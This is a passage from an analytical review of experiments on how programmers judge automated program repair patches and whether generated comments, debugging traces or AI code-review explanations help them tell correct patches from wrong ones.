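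In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) separated correct suggestions from wrong ones. Their 40 participants were graduate and senior undergraduate students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each worked on four of nine real Java defects, with about 30 minutes for each. They got no suggestion for one defect, the original developers' fix for another, a correct machine patch for a third and a wrong machine patch for a fourth, in random order. All the suggestions passed the tests. The researchers warned participants that passing did not prove a fix correct, but did not tell them who or what had written each suggestion.

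Participants submitted a correct patch 93% of the time when given a correct suggestion from either source, and in 15 of 40 sessions (37.5%) when given no suggestion. When given a wrong suggestion, they submitted a correct patch in eight of 40 sessions (20%), and in 27 (67.5%) they submitted a patch that passed the tests but was wrong. The drop from 15 to eight was only weakly significant, but the increase in wrong patches that passed the tests was very clear. More experienced participants were no better at resisting wrong suggestions.

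Participants solved more than a third of the defects with no suggestion, so some of the 93% must reflect their own debugging and not their judgment of the suggestion. The 93% and 67.5% therefore shouldn't be treated as acceptance rates. If they were, they would give a d' of about 1.0, nearly twice the figure for the students in Amsterdam.

The participants did sense a difference. After each task they rated the suggestion from 0 to 10, giving correct machine patches 8.75 on average and wrong ones 6.05. One wrote that a wrong patch seemed to be "treating symptoms rather than disease". Eladawy and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could learn to spot bad suggestions with practice. The ratings are better evidence than the submitted patches that participants could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. But 6.05 is a fairly favorable rating for code that does not work, and most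 people who received such code still submitted a wrong patch. At the end, participants put their likelihood of using such a tool at 9 out of 10.

The researchers also asked participants to describe the cause of each defect. The answers showed no real understanding in 27 of the 89 cases with correct suggestions and in 30 of the 40 with wrong ones. Participants who had not understood the defect submitted the suggestion as their own patch about as often when it was wrong (23 of 30 cases) as when it was correct (20 of 27). A clear explanation of the cause might therefore improve their judgment even if it does not discuss the patch. The numbers are small, however, and the researchers had to infer understanding from brief written answers.

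## Summaries and comments added to patches

Researchers were adding text to machine patches well before language models could write it. Studies published between 2012 and 2020 tested such text on programmers, measuring how well they understood the patched code, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. No study had programmers judge whether the patches were correct. All the studies included patches from GenProg, an early repair tool for C programs. GenProg deletes, inserts or replaces statements, copying code from elsewhere in the same program, until the tests pass.

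### Documentation generated from the change

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) studied how easily developers could maintain machine-patched code. They expected machine patches to be easier to work with if a comment described the change, so they adapted an existing program, DeltaDoc, to write the comments automatically.

DeltaDoc uses symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of real input values and records the conditions under which each statement runs. It analyzes the code before and after the patch, compares the results, and describes the differences in sentences of the form "When calling A(), If X, do Y Instead of Z". The original version kept its output short by dropping minor statements, function arguments and some conditions. Fry and colleagues restored these details because they preferred a complete description to a brief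 one, and machine patches are usually small.

For the uploads patch, such a tool might write "When calling read_upload(name), always remove `../` from name". This is true, and it avoids the invented explanation's false claim that the path always stays inside the directory. But it adds nothing to what the new line already shows. Fry and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to summarize what a patch does, not why someone made it.

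The 157 participants were 41 students and 116 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person read 23 50-line excerpts of C code from open-source programs. An excerpt could contain the original defect, a human patch the project had kept, a human patch it had later withdrawn, or a machine patch with or without the generated comment. The human patches included any notes their programmers had written when submitting them. Nobody saw two excerpts from the same bug.

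Each excerpt came with one question about a particular line, usually a line that the program reaches only after running the changed code. For example, participants had to give a variable's value on that line or the conditions under which the program would reach it. The question types came from an earlier study of what developers ask while maintaining software. Participants had no time limit but could not run the code. At least two people graded each answer, and the researchers dropped participants who scored below 34.7%, which left 102 people and about 2,100 answers.

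Documented machine patches were the only kind on which people scored better, on average, than on the original code, but the differences in accuracy between the kinds of patch were not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Compared with the original code, people took 10.6% less time to reach a correct answer on documented machine patches and 20.9% more on the human patches that projects had kept. The difference in time between these two kinds of patch was just significant (p < 0.048).

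That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comment, because the human patches also contained different code. Comparing the same machine patches with and without comments would isolate it. Only the commented patches saved time on average, which favours the comments, but Fry and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two. The times also exclude questions that people answered incorrectly.

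Participants' confidence in an answer correlated only weakly (0.18) with whether it was right. They also overrated comments. Many said comments make code maintainable, but the number of comments in an excerpt barely predicted how accurately they answered. In one excerpt from Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, comments made up almost half of the patch, including a programmer's note about a security protocol that the function shown did not deal with. Participants answered the question on that excerpt correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 57.2% across the whole study.

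### Understanding a patch that is wrong

Fry and colleagues explicitly set correctness aside. They took their machine patches from a published collection and relied on the report that every patch passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined that collection in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that GenProg had produced a correct patch for only two of its 105 defects. Of the 414 patches, 304 failed their own tests but had been accepted because the test scripts were faulty. The faults mainly affected PHP and the image library libtiff, which account for 15 of the 18 machine patches in Fry's 2012 study. Probably no more than two of the 18 were correct.

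Fry and colleagues' opening example shows that a bad patch can be easy to understand. A PHP function for comparing strings wrongly treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal. PHP's developers fixed it by deleting a faulty condition from that function. GenProg instead changed a different function, which trims unwanted characters such as spaces from the end of a string. The original code kept removing the last character as long as it was unwanted. The patched code always removes exactly one character, and the generated comment beside it reads "Do set len = len - 1".

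The comment is accurate, but on a plain reading of the printed code, the trimming function would now turn "report" into "repor". Fry and colleagues treated the two patches as equivalent because both had reportedly passed PHP's 8,471 other tests. Compared with questions about the original code, participants answered questions about the documented machine patch 6.05% more accurately and questions about the developers' patch 0.25% less accurately.

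A participant could therefore answer questions about a patch without judging whether it is correct. For example, they could get full marks by working out the exact value of `len`, without asking whether `len` should have that value.

Qi and colleagues similarly question the relevance of a study of understandability that did not expose how obviously wrong the patches were. They also suggest that the results were favourable because most of the patches deleted code, which left readers less to work out. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Deletion can't be the whole explanation, since the undocumented machine patches deleted just as much and did not save time on average. The objection about relevance is fair if anyone uses the study as evidence about code review, although Fry and colleagues did not present it that way.

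Comprehension still matters for review. In Eladawy and colleagues' experiment, most participants who received a wrong suggestion had not understood the defect. A question like those in the 2012 study could even expose the flaw in the uploads patch. If an experimenter asked for the value of `name` after the new line when a visitor sends `....//....//etc/passwd`, anyone who worked out the answer would see the original attack. But a real reviewer has to think of that input unprompted, and a comment that restates the change doesn't help with that.

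### Stated authors and visible old code

Research on trust in code repair came later and mostly from psychologists. In *Trust in Automated Software Repair*, Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues (2019) showed the same five GenProg patches to 24 student programmers and, in a second experiment, to 24 professionals. They told half of each group that GenProg had made the patches and the other half that a human programmer called Bill had.

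The researchers also showed some participants patches that deleted the replaced lines, and showed others patches that left those lines in the file as comments. The researchers considered the commented version more transparent because a reader could see the original code.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the students gave the patches an average trustworthiness of 4.87 when they believed GenProg had made them and 3.44 when they believed Bill had. The professionals' ratings did not differ significantly between the two authors. Keeping the old code visible had no significant effect on trustworthiness or willingness to use the patches in either group, which is unsurprising, since everyone saw the patches side by side with the earlier version anyway.

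Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to rely on the patches' author. Ratings for Bill fell during the session from 3.31 to 2.10 among students and from 3.38 to 1.83 among professionals, while ratings for GenProg hardly changed. The researchers suggest that GenProg's repairs look odd, and that people expect things of a human programmer that they don't expect of a machine.

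These results don't establish that experience protects programmers from being swayed by a patch's stated author. Each combination of author and patch style had only six people in each experiment, so an effect could reach significance in one group and miss it in the other by chance. The researchers did not directly test whether the two groups responded differently. The professionals were also about 16 years older on average, so any real difference could be due to age rather than experience.

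The ratings also don't show whether the participants' trust was justified. Participants saw that every patch passed its listed tests, and the experiment included no patches that the researchers had identified as wrong. The students may have underrated the patches they credited to Bill, if the repairs were sound, or given GenProg's patches too high a rating, if some were only plausible.

### Header comments and willingness to use a patch

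A weakness of this design was that it credited "Bill" with code no human would write. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) addressed this in a follow-up with 51 programmers, who had an average of eight years' experience. One group reviewed repairs written by humans and were told that Bill had written them, while the other reviewed repairs generated by GenProg and were told so. Within each group, half saw code with comments in its headers and half saw the same code without them. After each repair, participants rated its trustworthiness and chose "Use" or "Don't Use".

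The source made a large difference to every outcome, and the comments made none that the researchers could detect:

| Outcome | Human repairs | GenProg repairs | Effect of header comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the repair (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.95 | Not significant |
| Willingness to rely on the author (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.54 | Not significant |
| Estimated chance of choosing "Use" | 75.9% | 41.0% | Not significant |

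There was also no significant interaction, so the experiment gives no sign that comments help a machine's repairs more than a human's.

This is weak evidence about explanations, because the comments described the surrounding program rather than explaining the repairs, and they were the same before and after the change. Alarcon and colleagues note that participants had no reason to credit the comments to Bill or GenProg. The display took participants straight to the changed lines, so some may never have read the headers. With about a dozen people in each combination, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

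The null result also depends on the researchers' decision to remove one of the five repairs from all the analyses after seeing the answers. In the human-repair group, everyone who saw that repair without header comments chose to use it, compared with about 35% of those who saw it with comments. The researchers explain that the change was so small that people probably considered it safe, but that doesn't explain why so few people used it when it had comments. The gap may well be due to chance in groups this small, but comments did seem to discourage people from using this repair.

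In other settings, comments can change how people judge code even when the code itself stays the same. Alarcon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which they altered only the comments in working code, and programmers then trusted it less and were less willing to reuse it. In that case, the comments moved people towards rejecting good code.

The effect of source, which Alarcon and colleagues describe as a bias against automated repair, is hard to interpret because their two groups saw different code as well as different names. When Ryan and colleagues kept the code the same, neither students nor professionals rated repairs attributed to Bill as more trustworthy. Much of the later preference for Bill may therefore have come from the repairs themselves. Some of it probably came from the description, since Alarcon and colleagues report that participants trusted GenProg less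 even before they saw any code. However, the questionnaire was unreliable at that stage because its items agreed poorly with one another.

The choice between "Use" and "Don't Use" is the outcome in these experiments closest to accepting or rejecting a patch. It would give separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong patches if the researchers had included patches known to be wrong. Instead, they chose GenProg repairs that closely matched earlier ones experts had rated correct or at least viable, and they treated all the repairs as reliable, though they acknowledge that some of GenProg's may have fitted the tests too narrowly. Participants rejected more than half of GenProg's repairs. Those rejections were all mistakes if the repairs were all correct, but if some repairs were wrong, part of the apparent bias against GenProg came from reviewers correctly rejecting bad patches.

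Participants wrote 90 negative remarks about how GenProg's repairs would perform and 42 about how the human repairs would perform, while the numbers of positive remarks were similar. The researchers sorted the remarks by subject and tone but did not report which objections were right, so we can't tell from the remarks whether participants had found real faults or just disliked unfamiliar code.

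## Reviewing patches with and without a language model's explanation

In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Sungmin Kang and three colleagues asked 20 programmers to judge whether patches made by AutoSD were correct. Half of the patches came with the tool's debugging trace. The studies of generated comments did not include this task. This study is closer to the basic experiment than any other described so far, although it is small and only one part of a paper about the tool.

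### How AutoSD produces a trace

Kang and colleagues argue that most repair tools have no useful reasoning to show. A faithful account of how GenProg found a patch, for instance, would mostly list failed attempts. They therefore had a language model follow scientific debugging, a method Andreas Zeller described in 2009 for human programmers. The programmer writes down a hypothesis about the bug, predicts what they would see if it were true, runs an experiment, records the observation and draws a conclusion.

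AutoSD sends the model a description of this method along with the faulty function, the failing test, the error message and any bug report. The model replies with a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. The experiment is either a debugger command that pauses the program at a chosen line and prints a value, or a small edit followed by a rerun of the failing test. Ordinary software runs the experiment and adds the real result to the text. The model then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. After at most three rounds, it writes the patch.

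For the uploads function, an invented trace might look like this:

| Stage | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | `read_upload` uses the name without cleaning it, so `../` leads out of the directory | Removing `../` from the name will fix this |
| Prediction | The path will still contain `../` | The failing test will pass |
| Experiment | Pause at the `return` line and print `path` | Add the `replace` line and rerun the test |
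| Observation | `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd` | The test passes |
| Conclusion | Supported | Supported, debugging finished |

Both observations are true, but the patch is wrong. The first helps a reviewer because it shows what the attack does inside the program. The second adds little because every plausible patch passes that test.

Real experimental results make the tool itself more reliable. When Kang and colleagues let the model invent the results, the share of runs that ended in a plausible patch fell from 73% to 63%. With real results, patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to be plausible if the model had declared debugging finished, but with invented results they were 11 points less likely.

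The model's declaration that debugging is finished is a weaker guide to correctness. Among bugs for which AutoSD found a plausible patch, it correctly repaired 89% when the model made this declaration and 82% when it did not. The declaration should make a reviewer only slightly more confident in the patch.

The trace also takes time to produce. AutoSD took nine minutes and 22 seconds on average to generate ten patches, while the same model took just under two minutes when asked for the patches directly. Both methods correctly repaired about as many bugs. AutoSD repaired 113 in one collection of Java bugs and 76 in another, compared with 110 and 87 for the direct method. The extra time is therefore worthwhile mainly if the trace helps the reviewer.

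### Twelve patches and twenty reviewers

The researchers chose 12 Python bugs for the human study. Six were real bugs in open-source projects, taken from the BugsInPy collection. The other six came from Almost-Right HumanEval (ARHE), the researchers' own collection of short programming exercises with bugs. They made these bugs by altering working solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and kept the versions that failed exactly one test.

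All 12 patches made the originally failing test pass. This is a slightly weaker requirement than plausibility, because a patch can pass that test and make another fail. The researchers used the developers' own patches to determine which of the 12 were correct.

They divided the patches into two sets of six, each with four correct patches and two wrong ones. One wrong patch in each set came from the real bugs and the other from the exercises. The participants were 14 students with at least a year of Python experience and six professionals from a software-testing company with three to ten years of work experience. Each person judged one set, so each patch had ten reviewers.

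Each participant saw traces with three of the six patches, chosen at random. This gave 60 judgments with traces and 60 without.

The screen showed the faulty code on the left, the patch in the middle and any trace on the right. At first, the trace was collapsed to one line per hypothesis, coloured green if the model had marked it as supported, red if rejected and yellow if undecided. Participants could click on a line to read the details or rely on the colours alone.

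After a practice task, participants had 30 to 40 minutes to review their six patches, shown in random order. For each patch, they said whether it was correct (yes, no or unsure) and gave a short reason, which let the researchers look for careless answers. If a patch came with a trace, they also said whether the trace had helped.

### Results by patch

Kang and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the ground truth, so "unsure" was always inaccurate. They report accuracy separately for each patch, and it changed in these directions when reviewers had the trace:

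| Patches | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs, correct patch (4) | 3 | 0 | 1 (BIP003) |
| Real bugs, wrong patch (2) | 2 (BIP002, BIP004) | 0 | 0 |
| Exercises, four correct and two wrong (6) | 2 | 3 | 1 (ARHE105) |
| All (12) | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Review times did not differ significantly for any patch, even though the trace gave people more to read. Participants generally found the trace helpful for eight of the 12 patches.

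Higher accuracy on seven of the 12 patches would be weak evidence on its own. Eight of the patches were correct, so a trace that only made reviewers more willing to accept patches could have raised accuracy on all eight. A reviewer who accepted every patch without reading it would have scored 67%.

The two wrong patches among the real bugs are more informative. Accuracy rose on both with an explanation, whereas accepting patches more readily would normally lower it. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not accepting explained patches blindly.

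The "unsure" answers weaken that argument somewhat. Suppose that without a trace, two of five reviewers reject a wrong patch, two are unsure and one accepts it. With the trace, three reject it and two accept it. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but the share who accept the wrong patch doubles from 20% to 40%.

Nothing indicates that this happened with BIP002 or BIP004, but the accuracy figures can't rule it out. It is a real possibility, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". For the same reason, the accuracy figures don't give the acceptance rate for wrong patches, which d' and c both require. They do give it for correct patches, where accuracy and the acceptance rate are the same.

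### A failed trace, a cautious verdict and a convincing mistake

The trace for BIP002 showed that the debugging had failed. The model's first hypothesis was that the program added items in the wrong order, and it set a breakpoint at the suspected line. The failing test never reached that line, so there was no value to print. Its output then began to suggest that the test itself was wrong. None of the hypotheses held up, but AutoSD still produced a patch, which was wrong.

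Only 16% of the people who saw this trace found it helpful, which fits one person out of six. Yet they judged the patch more accurately than those who did not see it. The trace gave little insight into the bug, but it showed that the tool had not diagnosed the bug correctly.

The most popular example, BIP006, was the correct patch that converts text to lower case. The trace showed that the program held the word "Chunked" with a capital letter, which caused the bug. One student said the trace showed which part of the code to look at. Of the people who saw the trace, 75% found it helpful.

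With BIP003, the trace made people more cautious about a correct patch. They said they needed more information to judge it, which counted against their accuracy. In practice, this kind of error delays a fix but doesn't let a bug through. An analysis that left out "unsure" answers might not show a decline in accuracy.

ARHE105 is the worrying case because the participants who got it wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. If they also accepted the patch, it must have been one of the two wrong ones among the exercises.

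Explanations led people to accept one of the four wrong patches. Kang and colleagues call this somewhat rare because they count it as one patch out of all 12, but it could only have happened with the four wrong ones. One in four is not rare, though four patches are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

The main difference between BIP002 and ARHE105 seems to be how visible the bad reasoning was. Traces can help reviewers tell correct patches from wrong ones if they tend to look worse when the patch is wrong. AutoSD's traces sometimes do, because the debugger can contradict the model. The researchers examined 25 cases in which the model had rejected all its hypotheses, and in 13 of them the program never reached the lines the model had tried to inspect. A summary written after the patch would normally leave out such failures.

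This may be a reason to prefer traces to summaries, and the researchers argue that traces are more reliable because they contain real results. But they compared traces only with giving no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the observed values helped or whether an ordinary paragraph about the bug would have worked as well.

### What students and professionals thought

More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, compared with only one of the six professionals. Ten of the 14 students said they missed the traces when they did not have them.

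The students used the traces in several ways. Some worked through the patch themselves before comparing their thinking with the model's. Others read the trace first to find out where to look or to understand what the code was supposed to do. Some went straight to the printed values to reconstruct how the bug had arisen. People who form their own view first are probably better protected against a case like ARHE105, but the study did not compare these habits.

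Half of the professionals agreed that explanations would be important in a repair tool, compared with 70% of all participants. The professionals found the traces too wordy, though, and wanted them inside their usual programming environment. They also wanted the traces to refer to the specification or the "business logic" (the rules the program exists to carry out). Otherwise, they said, they would have to verify the trace rigorously, and even then it would have limited value.

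This objection matters for judging correctness because a debugger cannot show what the program is supposed to do. The invented trace for the uploads function does not include the rule that no file outside the directory may be opened. Seeing that rule might lead a reviewer to test other inputs, which a passing test alone gives them less reason to do.

The gap in satisfaction doesn't show that traces help students more than professionals. Six professionals made only 18 judgments in total with a trace, too few to tell whether their accuracy improved. They may have disliked a tool that helped them, as most readers of the BIP002 trace did.

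### How strong is the evidence?

The preprint reported the improvements without a significance test for accuracy. The journal version adds a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. By this test, explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.05).

This test assumes that the values are independent, but each participant gave six judgments and each patch received ten. Kang and colleagues do not say whether they compared individual judgments, participants' scores or patches' scores. They do not mention any adjustment for repeated judgments by the same person.

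Everyone worked in both conditions, so a skilled reviewer raised the accuracy of both, and a test that ignores this is, if anything, more cautious. Repeated judgments can still make the result look stronger than it is if the effect of traces varies between reviewers or patches. If two or three revealing traces produced most of the benefit, the 120 judgments are much weaker evidence about the next patch than 120 independent judgments would be.

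The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the test compared the 60 judgments with traces to the 60 without, a two-sided p just below 0.05 would require about 11 more correct verdicts with traces, such as 41 against 30. That is a difference of 18 percentage points, which would be very useful if it were real. But a study this small can reach significance only when the observed difference is large, so the true effect is probably smaller.

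The evidence that traces help is weaker when counting patches instead of judgments. If traces made no difference and each of the nine patches whose accuracy changed was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least seven going up would be about 9%. For the real bugs, the chance of at least five of six going up would be about 11%.

The evidence is most limited for wrong patches, where it matters most. Participants made 40 judgments of wrong patches, about 20 of them with a trace. If they had accepted six of those 20, or 30%, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%, even if the judgments were independent.

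The improvement on both BIP002 and BIP004 could also be luck. If every reviewer in two groups of five had a 60% chance of judging a patch correctly, the group with the trace would score higher 37% of the time by chance, and would do so on both patches about one time in seven. A convincing test would need more reviewers and many more wrong patches.

The traces also came from the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023. Later models repair more bugs and write more fluently, which could change the result in either direction. Their explanations may include the real cause of the bug more often, giving reviewers something true to check against the code. But their mistakes may also be harder to notice, so that wrong patches come with fewer warnings like BIP002's and more plausible arguments like ARHE105's.

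The experiment is modest evidence that a trace with real program values can help people judge patches, at least for real bugs in unfamiliar code. It is stronger evidence against the idea that traces only make people accept more patches, because reviewers with traces were more cautious about one correct patch and more accurate on two wrong ones. A larger study could plausibly overturn either conclusion.

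### Other experiments that come close

A brief search found no other experiment that shows reviewers the same patches with and without a written explanation and scores their verdicts for correctness. It also found none on security fixes. Several recent studies use part of this design.

The closest study on patches replaces the written explanation with program values. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, a tool that runs the program with each candidate patch and displays the results side by side. In its example, a bug in a Java mathematics library, the program multiplies two sample sizes of 1,500 and then multiplies the product by another number. The result is too large for Java's ordinary whole numbers, so it wraps round to a negative value, and the program then tries to take its square root.

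A repair tool produced 33 plausible patches for this bug. One wrong patch replaces the product with `n1*2*2`. The result is small enough to avoid the overflow, so the test passes. In a table of values, however, the supposed product of 1,500 and 1,500 would be 6,000 instead of 2,250,000. A reviewer who knows what the variable means can see that this is wrong without stepping through the program.

In an experiment with 28 participants, iFix improved the rate of successful bug fixing by 40% compared with inspecting the patches by hand, and by 8% compared with an earlier tool that filters patches by asking the developer questions. Against the same two alternatives, it cut the time taken by 36% and 33% and raised confidence in the final patch by 50% and 20%. This supports the idea that observed values are a useful part of AutoSD's traces. But participants chose among candidate patches to fix a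 bug, as in the experiment by Cambronero and colleagues, so the success rates don't measure how often they would accept a wrong patch presented on its own. iFix also groups similar patches, which may account for some of the benefit.

Two studies on security did not compare reviewers who had explanations with reviewers who had none. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) had 24 participants use two versions of an explanation tool to decide whether warnings from a code scanner were real vulnerabilities. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the versions and varied much more with the material. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 possible decisions.

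In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight doctoral students wrote fixes for vulnerabilities with or without a language model. Their fixes passed 50% of the security tests with the model and 44% without it, a difference that means little with only eight people. The students said they relied on the model because they understood the vulnerabilities poorly. Reviewers with this problem most need an explanation but are least able to check it, though the pilot did not vary the explanations.

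Other experiments vary the text but do not score judgments of correctness. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers machine-written solutions to a programming problem, with or without generated comments. They measured adoption by how closely the programmers' submitted code resembled the machine's. Comments significantly affected adoption regardless of experience, but similarity to a machine's solution does not show whether a programmer judged it well. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied how much explanation a reviewing model provided and measured agreement with its recommendation.

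The most serious challenge to AutoSD's result comes from an experiment on generated assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers judge them. For the uploads function, an assertion might state that the path always lies inside `/srv/uploads`. Judging an assertion takes much the same skill as judging a patch, since the programmer has to compare a claim with what the code does.

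The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. If every answer was either "correct" or "incorrect", these figures give a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33. The programmers therefore discriminated about as well as the students in Amsterdam, but tended to accept instead of reject. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

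Kaufman's experiment had more than four times as many participants as AutoSD's and is three years newer, so its result deserves more weight on the general question of whether explanations help people judge generated code. It does not directly contradict the AutoSD study, because Kaufman's participants judged assertions with a description in words, while AutoSD's judged patches with a record of the program running. Reviewers may benefit from new facts about the program's behaviour but not from a restatement of what the code is meant to do, which could explain both results. Testing this would require giving reviewers the same patches with a trace, with a summary and with no explanation.

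## How the amount of explanation changes trust, agreement and review time

Longer explanations might help reviewers more than short ones, or might only increase their trust. Gao and colleagues tested this with 34 programmers. They displayed the same AI review of each code change at three lengths and recorded how much the programmers said they trusted the tool, how often they followed its verdict and how long they took.

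### One review at three lengths

The researchers chose nine pull requests from a public collection of algorithms written in Python. Each changed fewer than 55 lines and required only basic programming knowledge to follow. The project had accepted four and rejected five, and the researchers used those decisions as the ground truth.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reviewed each change in two steps. It first wrote comments and recommended accepting or rejecting the change. It then explained each comment by identifying the code that prompted it, how that code led to the comment, and how the comment affected the verdict. The researchers told the model to write its comments before its verdict, which makes the two more likely to be consistent, but they note that this doesn't guarantee the verdict was actually based on the comments.

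If the uploads patch had been in the experiment, the shortest display would have shown participants only the word "reject" below the code. In the middle version, a panel beside the code might have added the heading "Incomplete sanitisation" and a sentence saying that `replace` makes a single pass. The longest version would also have highlighted the `replace` line, and participants could have hovered over it to read how it led to the comment and the verdict. In the real reviews, each change had five to ten comments, which covered documentation, variable names and formatting as well as correctness, so a serious objection could appear among several minor ones.

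Gao and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Sixteen worked as developers and eight were students, and on average they rated their own Python skills at 3.18 out of 5. Each person reviewed all nine changes, three with each display. They accepted or rejected each change and wrote a reason. After each set of three, they answered seven questions about their trust in the tool.

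| | Verdict alone | Verdict and comments | Verdict, comments and code explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the added text | None | 320 words | 793 words |
| Perceived trust (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI's verdict | 66.67% (68 of 102) | 89.22% (91 of 102) | 77.45% (79 of 102) |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Median time per change | 132 seconds | 124 seconds | 130 seconds |

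### The gap between reported trust and agreement

Perceived trust rose with each addition of text, while agreement was highest with the comments alone. In overall tests, the display significantly affected both. The researchers then compared the displays in pairs to find which ones differed. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, because making more comparisons increases the risk of a false positive.

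| Comparison | Trust, corrected p | Agreement, corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone and comments | 0.14 | Below 0.001 |
| Verdict alone and code explanations | Below 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Comments and code explanations | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Compared with seeing the verdict alone, participants trusted the tool more when they saw the code explanations and agreed with it more often when they saw the comments. No other differences in trust or agreement remained.

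Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between perceived trust and trust shown in behaviour, because the display that people said they trusted most was not the one they followed most. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing the two displays that contained text, and neither difference between them (0.22 points of trust and 12 judgments out of 102) remained significant after correction. The paper also compares averages for each display, which don't show whether the people who reported more trust also agreed more often.

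On the individual trust questions, the display significantly affected whether participants thought the tool worked well, was reliable and could outperform a novice. It also affected whether they liked using the tool for decisions, although that result would not remain significant after correcting for the seven questions. There was weaker evidence (p = 0.08) that it affected whether they felt safe relying on the tool to get the right answers. Participants may therefore have seen the tool as more capable without feeling much safer relying on it.

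A study of spreadsheets also found that people can trust a tool more without understanding the faults better. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups and showed them all the same three faulty cells, which a tool had flagged. One group saw only a suspicion score, while the others also got a bar chart of the factors behind it, general sentences about those factors or an explanation written by the researchers. Average trust in the tool was 3.57 out of 5 with the score alone, 3.87 with the chart, 4.23 with the general sentences and 4.27 with the researchers' explanation. The chart group reported more trust than the score-only group but described the faults slightly less well, averaging 1.12 out of 2 compared with 1.40. Both differences could be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests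 for trust. Every flagged cell was faulty, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations made people trust a false alarm.

### Does more detail give reviewers more to contest?

Gao and colleagues suggest that agreement fell when they added the code explanations because participants had more to disagree with. A short comment may make a verdict seem reasonable without giving the reader much to check. A longer explanation includes claims about particular lines, and a reader can disagree with any of them. On this hypothesis, added detail makes a tool look more credible but also makes its verdicts easier to dispute.

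Some of the participants' written reasons support this. Only participants who had the code explanations wrote that they doubted the AI's reasoning or disagreed with it. One accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting and wrote that "the argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it". Another followed the AI on what they called a gut feeling, but wanted to run the code and test it. Participants mentioned the AI 11 times when they had the code explanations, nine times when they had only the comments and never when they had the verdict alone. They gave no specific reason for their decision 13 times with the verdict alone, nine times with the comments and eight times with the code explanations.

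References to the AI made up only 3.42% of the reasons the researchers coded. Most participants wrote about the code itself, especially its readability and correctness. Participants who saw only a verdict had no reasoning to dispute, so nothing can be inferred from their not mentioning any. It is more useful to compare the two displays with text, where the total number of mentions was almost the same and only their tone differed.

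The lower agreement may have other causes. The researchers suggest that the highlighted code may have drawn attention away from the comments, in which case participants could have disagreed because they missed the main argument. The longest display also had more words than the middle one and attached them to particular lines, so an experiment would have to vary length and position separately to find out which one matters.

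Even if the extra detail made people more critical, it did not improve their answers by the researchers' standard. The AI's verdict matched the project's decision on all nine changes, so whenever participants overruled the AI, their answers counted as wrong. This included the person who noticed a contradiction in the AI's argument. In that case the reasoning appeared to break down but the verdict still matched the project's decision, whereas AutoSD's failed trace for BIP002 came with a wrong patch.

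### What agreement means when the AI is always right

Because the AI was always right by the project's standard, agreeing with it was the same as being accurate, and a participant who copied every verdict without looking at the code would have scored 100%. The comments appear to have raised accuracy from 67% to 89%, but they may have done so either by helping people see what was good or bad about each change or by persuading them to defer to the AI.

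A general readiness to accept patches probably doesn't explain the increase. Five of the nine verdicts were rejections, so someone who accepted every patch would have agreed with the AI only 44% of the time. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for the two kinds of verdict, so it lacks the acceptance rates needed to calculate d' and c. However, the researchers have published every participant's decisions, which would allow someone to calculate those rates.

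The researchers say their results can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong verdict. They kept the quality of the verdicts constant to isolate the effect of the display, and they propose a follow-up that would include flawed verdicts. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Even the shortest display gave participants the AI's verdict, so the 67% doesn't measure how well they could judge the changes alone.

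A programming error also complicates the comparison. To assign sets of tasks to displays at random, the researchers' program sorted a list using a random result for each comparison between two items. Sorting methods rely on consistent results, and random ones make some orders more likely than others, so some changes appeared with a particular display more often than they should have. If the changes on which people readily agreed with the AI appeared more often with the comments, agreement would be higher there whatever the comments said. Each participant still had one easy, one medium and one hard change with each display, which reduces this risk, but the researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

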